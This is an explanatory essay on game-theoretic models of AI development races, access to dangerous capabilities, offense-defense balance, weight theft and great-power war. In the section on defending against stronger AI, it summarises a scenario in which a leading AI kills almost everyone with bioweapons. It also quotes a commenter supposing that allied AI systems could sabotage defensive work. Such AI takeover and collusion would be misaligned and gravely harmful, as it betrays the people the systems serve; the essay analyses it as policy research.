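*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work, or to race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. It similarly concludes that when the states are nearly equal, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very severe. A wider gap creates a new danger. In some cases, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a careful rival. If the states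 think a catastrophe would be severe enough, both pause.

A longer lead can make the leader safer and the follower more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A bitter enemy that is far behind may feel it has little to lose by taking risks.

The follower's recklessness matters more if it can cause a disaster without winning, for example in a failed test. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Each side chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions affected the risk, provided that neither side knows its capability, enmity is 1, and the two contribute equally to the danger. The exception is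 when the danger is low enough for full precautions.

### What rivals know about the gap

In the formula above, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If the two scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With $m = 1$, a state that is half a unit ahead wins 62% of the time. With $m = 10$, it wins more than 99% of the time. Decisive races are usually riskier, because a small cut in safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning. As $m$ approaches zero, cutting corners gains almost nothing and both states take full precautions.

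Learning a rival's capabilities can then lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, or raise it, because states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. When a small advantage settles the race, the close cases are so dangerous that public knowledge of capabilities is worse than each state knowing only its own. Public knowledge is safer when luck plays a larger part. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of $m = 6$, where a lead of half a unit wins 95% of the time.

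Armstrong and colleagues found that information tends to raise the danger, but in their model the higher score always wins. Their warning about public information therefore applies to highly decisive races, not all races. In the newer model, as in theirs, the race is never riskier when states know nobody's capability than when each knows its own.

The paper's historical examples fit both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and quickly built its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed two close rivals where they stood and turned a low American priority into a high one. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, and arms build-ups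 are an imperfect guide to how much safety testing a developer would skip.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

The formula $s = \Delta/e$ assumes that the leader gets the whole prize even if it finishes only slightly ahead, so any further lead is useful only as time for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms choosing how fast to develop AI, instead assumes that each firm earns profits throughout, and that these grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. A leader that slows down therefore loses profit as its rival catches up.

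The safe level of capability rises at a constant speed $g$, where full-speed development has a speed of 1. There is no hazard while the more advanced firm is at or below that level. When that firm is above it, both firms face a common hazard $\lambda$, which is constant in the simplest version of the model. A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller proportional rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the safe level, $g$. The model has three regions.

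| Hazard | What can be stable | With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When two equally capable firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra $1-g$ of capability per unit of time, which raises each firm's profit at the rate $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the hazard is below this rate, both firms are better off racing. If it is between this rate and the upper cutoff, both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

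The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the hazard by slowing down on its own. It needs a lead before slowing down has any effect.

But a long lead can make restraint less attractive. Take the numbers in the table, with a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, and suppose that the leader is exactly at the safe level. If it slows down, the follower will race until it draws level, and then both will pace. Let $G$ be the size of the lead. In units of the leader's current profit, the model's payoffs make slowing down worth

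$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{15}e^{-6G},$$

while racing forever is worth about 0.345. With a lead of 0.1, slowing down is worth 0.370, so the leader slows. With a lead of 0.5 it is worth 0.337, so the leader races. The switch comes at a lead of about 0.29. A leader with a small advantage soon reaches the safe and profitable state in which both firms pace, but one with a large advantage would first have to watch most of it disappear. If the hazard were above 1, the leader would slow down whatever the size of its lead.

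A leader's willingness to slow down therefore depends largely on whether the reward for being ahead is all-or-nothing. A state that only wants to avoid defeat might use a year of lead it doesn't need to work on safety. A company that sells access to its models earns more for every month its product is better than the alternatives, and its investors would notice if giving up some of that lead reduced its earnings.

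Gan's model falls in between. A head start improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize without guaranteeing it, so a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. In this calibration, a lead weakens the incentive to hurry, but only slowly. When three developers are level, each month of speed raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its odds of the prize. The gain is 2.1% for a leader one year ahead and 1.3% for a leader two years ahead.

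### Seeing whether a rival has slowed

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask what two evenly matched firms would need in order to stop. In this earlier model, firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Only further advances create danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

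Near-equality between two firms need not be disastrous if each sees at once when the other stops. Both then stop by a predictable point, when further development is no longer worth the hazard even against a rival that has already stopped. Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's profit by 3% if its rival stood still, and that the hazard for the month is 4%. The firm would rather stop, and it knows it can do so without being overtaken, because its rival will see it stop and then face the same choice.

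If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, there are stable outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When a firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, firms may stop immediately or race forever, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse because each firm becomes tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

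Developers also keep some of their best models private for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag $L$ between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can secretly break an understanding to pace development and build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival responds, where $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development.

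The effect of secrecy depends on the hazard. Firms won't pace if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, even with almost no lag, but they can sustain pacing at any lag if it is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest workable lag is about 0.6 units of time when the hazard is 0.9 and 0.2 when it is 0.7, so firms need more transparency when the danger is smaller. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could commit itself by letting an outside evaluator track its internal models and reveal their progress before deployment. Even then, racing remains possible whenever there is a lag.

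### A shared catastrophe that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first drafted in December 2025, models the moment when two states could each deploy AGI. Deploying costs $I$. The system is aligned with probability $\pi$, in which case it is worth $V$ to the state that deployed it and nothing to the other. Otherwise, a catastrophe causes each state a loss of $D$. The state that deploys expects a payoff of $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$, and a state that waits while the other deploys expects $-(1-\pi)D$. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so each state prefers to deploy first whenever $V > I/\pi$.

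Deployment has a positive expected value only if $V$ is above $(I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$. The range between the two thresholds is the "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If $I$ is 10, $\pi$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 200, the region runs from 20 to 220. If $D$ rises to 400, the region extends to 420, but states still start to deploy at 20.

Concern about safety can make things worse by giving a state a reason to deploy first. Suppose a state believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 50% chance. Going first reduces the expected cost of catastrophe by 20, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even if success were worth nothing.

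This result differs from that of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly because the two models make different assumptions about what happens if a player waits. In the suicide region, the rival deploys immediately with the same chance of success, so waiting can't prevent the catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces the hazard, and its rival may slow down too once it has caught up.

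The follower's share of the prize also matters. If the follower received a quarter of the value, the threshold in the example would double from 20 to 40, and if it received half, no prize would be large enough to make a state rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the cost of misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Once a race is under way, the argument goes, players assume their opponent will rush.

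That assumption is plausible for two rivals who are level and close to the finish, but much less so for a leader who knows that its rival is a year behind. That leader would gain something by waiting, since in the model the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. The suicide region therefore seems to describe what can happen once a lead has run out, and we can infer little from it about how a leader would behave before then.

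### Buying time by speeding up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, which put the leading country four to eight months ahead of the next. If the leader halted, its rival would take roughly a year to catch up. Catching up probably takes longer than the lead because the rival makes some of its progress by learning from the leader, and would have less left to learn as the gap closed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between a leading and a following country, finds that the follower closes the gap faster if it relies little on learning from the leader. A six-month lead could therefore allow a longer pause if the rival learns from the leader than if it makes progress independently.

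A year's delay would help, but perhaps not enough. In Gan's scenario, racing has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. The best common rule that delays development by no more than 12 months lowers that to 47%, while a rule without that limit lowers it to 6%. The scenario also places three-quarters of the hazard of a full-speed takeoff in its last three months, so a leader that had used up its lead by then would face most of the danger after a rival had caught up.

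If leads are useful, it may make sense to lengthen them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, explains how speeding up American development could reduce racing with China. If the United States pooled its computing power and moved further ahead, it could use its longer lead to go more slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be especially valuable.

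The argument depends on China not responding. Forethought thinks that centralising western development might prompt China to centralise too, and China might do so faster and more efficiently. Suppose a merger would increase the American lead from six months to nine, and China's response wins back three. The lead is still six months, but both countries reach dangerous capabilities earlier, with less time for safety research. China might also try to slow the American project down, or try harder to steal its model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model), which could immediately erase most of the lead.

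A merged project might also fail to speed up development, because it could be more bureaucratic and less innovative. Even if the lead did grow, a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause. Forethought concludes that the overall effect on racing is unclear, though its best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race between the US and China.

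This objection is weaker against measures that lengthen the lead without speeding up the leader. Better security against theft would preserve an existing lead without making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. A rival might still respond by spying harder, but it would have less reason to speed up its own research.

### Pledges and pacing in 2026

Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who backed Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. If the executives were sincere, their statements suggest they don't believe they are in the region where only racing is possible, since firms there would be worse off if everyone slowed down. The statements fit the middle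 region well, because each firm there can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still race because it expects the others to race.

Gan's calculations show how little one developer might achieve by being the first to cut capability research. At the start, three developers each devote half of their computing power to it, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. One then cuts its share to a fixed level, and the other two choose their best response.

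| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of its rivals | Probability of catastrophe with one restrained | Probability if all follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, restraint by one developer achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. The rivals slow down somewhat, but whether they do depends on the size of the prize. When one developer holds back, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which encourages caution, but they are also closer to even odds, where an extra month of speed changes their chances most. For a small cut by one of $N$ developers, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times the value $B$ that each developer keeps without the prize. With three developers, the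 prize must be worth more than $3B$, and with four, more than $8B$. Below those values, rivals speed up. The calculation starts with three evenly matched developers, so it doesn't cover a leader that gives up part of a large lead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, leaves these incentives mostly unchanged. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

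The outside auditors could still make pacing easier if rivals could see their findings. If they examined private models and published the models' capabilities, a company would have less time to build a hidden lead. According to Gan, however, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. An auditor who reports only to the company's own board may catch dangerous faults, but competitors won't learn from the audit whether the company has slowed down.

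## Dangerous capabilities in few hands or many

Even if developers slowed down, they would still have to decide who may use the systems they had already built. Some capabilities, such as designing pathogens or finding flaws in software, could let a single reckless user do enormous damage. Wider access increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, but also the number with the means to prevent one.

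The case for restricting access starts from elementary probability. If each of $n$ actors independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, $P$ is 0.5% for one actor, 4.9% for ten and 39% for a hundred. Halving the number of actors roughly halves the risk when it is small, but reduces it by a much smaller proportion when it is high. Going from 1,000 actors to 500 only lowers $P$ from 99% to 92%. Additional years raise the risk in the same way as additional actors, so a sole actor whose $p$ stayed at 0.5% would have a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century.

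The formula uses the same $p$ for every actor, which can mislead. Suppose 99 actors each have a $p$ of 0.01% and one has a $p$ of 20%. The total risk is 20.8%. Taking the capability away from fifty of the careful actors would lower it to 20.4%, while taking it away from the reckless one would lower it to 1%. Reducing the number of actors is therefore a crude substitute for keeping the capability from reckless ones. If the reckless actor held a monopoly, the risk would be 20%, almost as high as with all 100 actors.

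The formula also treats $p$ as fixed. Threats of punishment can lower $p$, at least for people who care what happens to them, and defences can lower it for everyone by making attempts fail. If wider access strengthens those defences, $p$ falls as $n$ rises, and the total can rise or fall.

### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

The number of actors matters even when none of them is malicious. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have done the same, and it took only one who thought it harmless. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a pattern that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

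In their model, each of $N$ agents wants to act only if the action would do good overall. The action's true value is $V$, and each agent's estimate is $V$ plus a random error. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is below $x$, an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability $1 - F(-V)$, and the probability that at least one agent does so is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N.$$

Suppose $V$ is $-1$ and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one would do so 50% of the time, and with ten, 82%.

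The curse is much weaker for obviously terrible actions. If $V$ were $-3$, a group of a hundred would have only a 13% chance of including someone who mistook the action for a beneficial one. For existential risk, the curse matters most when the harm is hard to foresee, as it may be when a researcher decides whether to publish. Open publication could slow a race between AI developers, but one researcher who underestimates a finding's danger can release it to everybody.

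A group can reduce this danger without concentrating the capability. With five agents and the same assumptions as before, the probability of a harmful action depends heavily on who decides.

| Who decides | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% |
| One member, chosen arbitrarily | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% |

Giving the decision to a single actor removes the curse but leaves nobody to correct that actor's errors. A vote does better because independent errors tend to cancel out. In the model, it is therefore better to limit who can act alone while keeping many people involved in the decision. This works only if those who lose the vote respect it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to halt recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar in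 February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If a treaty needs every party's signature, the party most pessimistic about it decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of five states can block a resolution. More AI developers could therefore raise the chance both that somebody releases a dangerous system and that somebody blocks a useful agreement to slow down.

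Agents who know about the curse can partly correct for it. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't afflict every group, because people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where good and bad actions are equally common and the actions' true values vary as much as agents' errors in estimating them. They calculate that each of four agents should then act only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. By my arithmetic, that would lower the 50% given earlier to about 9%. But each agent needs a rough idea of how many others could act, and a developer may not know who else has made the same discovery.

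History gives some support to the unilateralists. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against their proposal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them in the right direction. We can't learn much about existential risk from this record, because nobody would be left to write the history of a unilateral action that killed everyone.

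### If one person could devastate the world

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that it had turned out to be possible to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have made the discovery anyway. Once the method was widely known, some people would have destroyed cities whatever the punishment.

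According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half for over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

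Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If all eight billion people had access to an easy weapon of mass destruction, that would mean over 8,000 potential attackers. Restricting access to a random 1% of the population would still leave about 80. Moderate concentration would therefore do little good, and access would have to shrink until authorities could vet everyone who had it.

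Sometimes it is enough to control one scarce input. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine and the rest of biology could remain open. If a dangerous technology needed only ingredients as common as glass and batteries, Bostrom argues that states would have to watch everybody. He describes a "freedom tag" that each citizen wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send recordings to an AI system, which alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

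Surveillance within one country would not be enough to prevent an engineered pandemic, because the pathogen could come from any state that failed to monitor its citizens. Bostrom therefore argues that some vulnerabilities would require strong global governance as well. He acknowledges that despots could use surveillance to suppress rebellion, and that a world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

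The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is getting more vulnerable. He has yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or any of the other technologies many people cite let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He also warns that policies designed for very unlikely, extreme cases tend to be bad. A single discovery could break a reassuring trend, as it does in Bostrom's story, but Hanson's objection is a good reason not to accept permanent universal surveillance based on the thought experiment alone.

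### When better tools help the defence

AI that makes software flaws easier to find helps both criminals and the companies that want to fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investments. In their models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, growing investment first favours the attacker and later the defender.

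In the cyberattack model, a system has $N$ flaws that nobody knows about. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. A flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is a "zero day", which the attacker can exploit. If the attacker spends $A$ units of effort and the defender $D$, with neither above $N$, the expected number of zero days is

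$$\frac{A(N-D)}{N}.$$

With ten flaws, the number that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises to 2.5 when each side spends five units of effort, then falls to zero when each spends ten. At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the defender blocks few of the attacker's discoveries. At high levels, the defender finds nearly everything. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, so they could make attacks easier for a while and then harder.

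We can add more attackers by combining this model with the at-least-one formula. Suppose that $n$ attackers search independently and each spends as much effort, $x$, as all the defenders together. The expected number of flaws that at least one attacker can exploit is

$$N\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

| Effort by each attacker and by the defenders | Exploitable flaws, one attacker | Exploitable flaws, ten attackers |
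|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The number of attackers matters a great deal when tools are weak but hardly at all when they are strong. Restricting access could therefore help during a dangerous transition but lose most of its value later. It could also backfire if it kept the tools from defenders. An attacker with eight units can expect 6.4 zero-days against defenders with two, four times as many as against defenders with eight.

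Defenders would eventually gain the advantage only if they could cover every point of attack. For software, they would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and they would have to install the fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders would benefit if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because the defender's search would then overlap more with the attacker's.

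Missile defence seems to be an exception. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and each surviving missile has a 50% chance of hitting a ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The attacker keeps benefiting as both sides invest more, since the defender can't build a solid wall of interceptors around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work. Vaccines resemble the missile case, because a vaccine against one pathogen doesn't protect against the next. But clean air in every building would protect against many pathogens.

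A larger advantage for attackers may not always do more harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate one, because deterrence is then expensive and any wars are large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller. This reasoning depends on both sides being states with armies, so it gives little reassurance about a pathogen that one person could release.

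### Defending against a much stronger AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants defensive technology to spread as widely as possible. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he criticises a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of its endings, the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

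Buterin thinks that existing ideas could make such an attack much harder. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, they would now infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. These are rough guesses, and Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. But he points out that even an imperfect defence could help, because a powerful AI that already had a lot to lose might not attempt an attack that would probably fail in part.

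Buterin expects developers with good AI tools to find the security flaws in critical code before releasing it, which is the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. To counter manipulation, he recommends a less uniform media environment and personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their users. He calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (2025).

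Defence would fail if the leading AI controlled the world's security forces, could disable everyone's defences by hacking, or dominated public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to defend themselves. Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. A large lead is therefore dangerous, even though it would also give the leader time for safety work. He still favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

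A commenter in the forum discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replied that AI systems would develop all these defences, and that the best systems in the scenario are allied with one another. They could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. Even hundreds of leading AI companies might provide few independent defenders, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. This is a serious problem for Buterin's argument about a hostile AI, but much less of one when the attacker is human, because the defenders' AI systems would then have no obvious reason to sabotage the work.

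### Open weights and the time to prepare

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, suspend suspicious accounts and give defenders early access. It loses these options once it releases the weights, because it can't recall the copies. The time defenders have to prepare is therefore the open-weight lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one.

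Whether a given lag is long enough depends on the defence. If open-weight models are six months behind, a software company with early access to the best closed model might find and fix most of the flaws in its software in that time, but nobody could fit new ventilation to a country's schools and hospitals. The same open-weight release could therefore be fairly safe for computer security but dangerous for biology.

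The danger also depends on misuse uplift, which is how much access to AI raises a person's chance of causing harm. If 1,000 people a year attempted a catastrophic attack, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a year would be about 1%. If an open-weight model made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, that probability would rise to about 9.5%. An uplift that helped only existing experts would add much less risk, unless many experts wanted to attack. Hanson's demand for data applies here too, because the true uplift can't be derived from any of these risk models.

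Buterin worries that hostility to open-weight models could leave defenders too far behind, but he doesn't think publishing a model's weights justifies speeding up frontier capabilities. An intermediate policy would give hospitals, software maintainers and public health agencies access first and release the weights later, if at all. Whoever decided which groups counted as defenders would hold a form of power.

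### Theft of model weights

Restricting access only works if nobody steals the model. Forethought argues that merging western AI projects would leave fewer security systems to break into and perhaps fewer models to steal. A merged project would also have a larger security budget and probably better access to government expertise. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might attract stronger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready.

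Suppose three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 27%, so merging the projects would improve security only if the merged project's chance of theft were lower than that. It might well be lower against criminals, who have limited resources, but perhaps not against a rival state that tried harder because of the merger.

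A merged project wouldn't necessarily have fewer weak points. Some, such as employees and buildings, increase with the total size of the operation, and a very large project could have more of them than several modest ones combined. Governments could also improve security without a merger by providing it to every developer or requiring each to meet a high standard. Forethought finds centralisation's overall effect on theft unclear, but thinks it is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China.

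The effects of a theft depend on the thief. If a state stole the weights of a sole project and kept them secret, two actors would hold the capability instead of one. If a criminal or a disgruntled employee posted the weights online, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, and nobody would have had time to prepare.

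## War between great powers and the balance of AI capability

If one state stole another's best AI model, the two might suddenly be almost equal in AI capability. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether near-equality in power makes war more or less likely. A war between great powers might be an existential catastrophe if it were fought with engineered pathogens or thousands of nuclear weapons, though most past wars between great powers were not.

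### Three theories of when great powers fight

Balance-of-power theory holds that an equal distribution of power keeps the peace, because a state that can't count on winning is careful about what it demands. Theories of preponderance, including hegemonic stability theory, hold that peace is safest when one state is much stronger than the others. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, quotes the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who reasoned that the stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants" and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Power transition theory holds that a dominant state keeps order while nobody can challenge it, and that war comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up.

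| Theory | When the risk of war is highest | Risk as power becomes more concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | One state dominates | Rises |
| Preponderance | Rivals are level | Falls |
| Power transition | A challenger is drawing level | Falls, but also depends on who is gaining |

Powell explains why the first two theories can both sound right. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, which favours peace. But its rival, knowing this, demands more, which favours war. Reasoning alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

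The number of great powers may matter as well as their relative strength. Two powers form one pair of potential enemies, while five form ten. In the 1960s, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that a state with many rivals pays less attention to each, which calms arms races. Kenneth Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. Wayman proposed in *Bipolarity and War* (1984) that both sides might be partly right, because Waltz was mainly discussing how power is divided among states, and Deutsch and Singer mainly how states group themselves into friends and enemies.

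### What the record of past wars shows

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the best-known early test in 1972. They compared the distribution of capabilities among the major powers with the amount of war between 1820 and 1965. Their concentration index uses the standard deviation of the powers' shares. With $n$ powers and $C$ as the sum of their squared shares, it is

$$\text{CON} = \sqrt{\frac{C - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}.$$

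The index is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one power has everything. Shares of 50, 30 and 20% give about 0.26. Two equal powers and eight equal powers both score 0, so a low score doesn't indicate how many powers there are.

Singer and his colleagues measured war in nation-months, so two countries fighting for six months count as 12. They found that an even distribution of power went with less war in the nineteenth century, but a concentrated one went with less war in the twentieth.

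Wayman reused their data, taking readings about every five years from 1815 to 1965 and counting the wars in the five years after each reading. He classed the system as bipolar when the two strongest of the four to eight major powers had over half of the group's combined capabilities, and as multipolar otherwise. The system was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars began in those years, slightly fewer than chance would predict. But three-quarters of the wars in multipolar periods were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those in bipolar periods were small.

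Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, finds that wars are most frequent when capabilities are moderately concentrated, and less frequent when concentration is low or high. Mansfield also separates concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality between them, and finds that the effect of each on war depends on the level of the other. A fall from five AI powers to two might therefore affect the risk of war differently from a growing gap between the two that remain.

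Wayman's figures make it doubtful that Mansfield's inverted U explains why Singer and his colleagues found opposite results in different centuries. That explanation would put the nineteenth century on the rising side of the curve and the twentieth on the falling side, where power is more concentrated. But power was least concentrated around 1900 and just before the Second World War, and the two largest wars followed these periods. Mansfield counted how often wars began, not how large they grew. For existential risk, the size of the largest war matters much more than the number of wars, so the equal end of his curve may not be safe.

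There are also very few cases. Between 1815 and 1945, only six wars had European great powers on both sides: the Crimean War, the War of Italian Unification, the Seven Weeks' War, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Tests that include wars between a great power and a smaller country have more cases, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen between the United States and China.

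Small choices in how researchers code the data can reverse the results. Wayman counted alliance blocs among the major powers only, and by his measure the 1950s were the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the AGI race model) counted blocs among all states, and by his measure the 1950s were among the four most multipolar decades. Wayman found that a move towards multipolar alliances preceded less war in the twentieth century, while Bueno de Mesquita found that it preceded more. Powell lists other studies that link peace to an equal distribution of power, link it to a preponderance of power, or find no significant relation.

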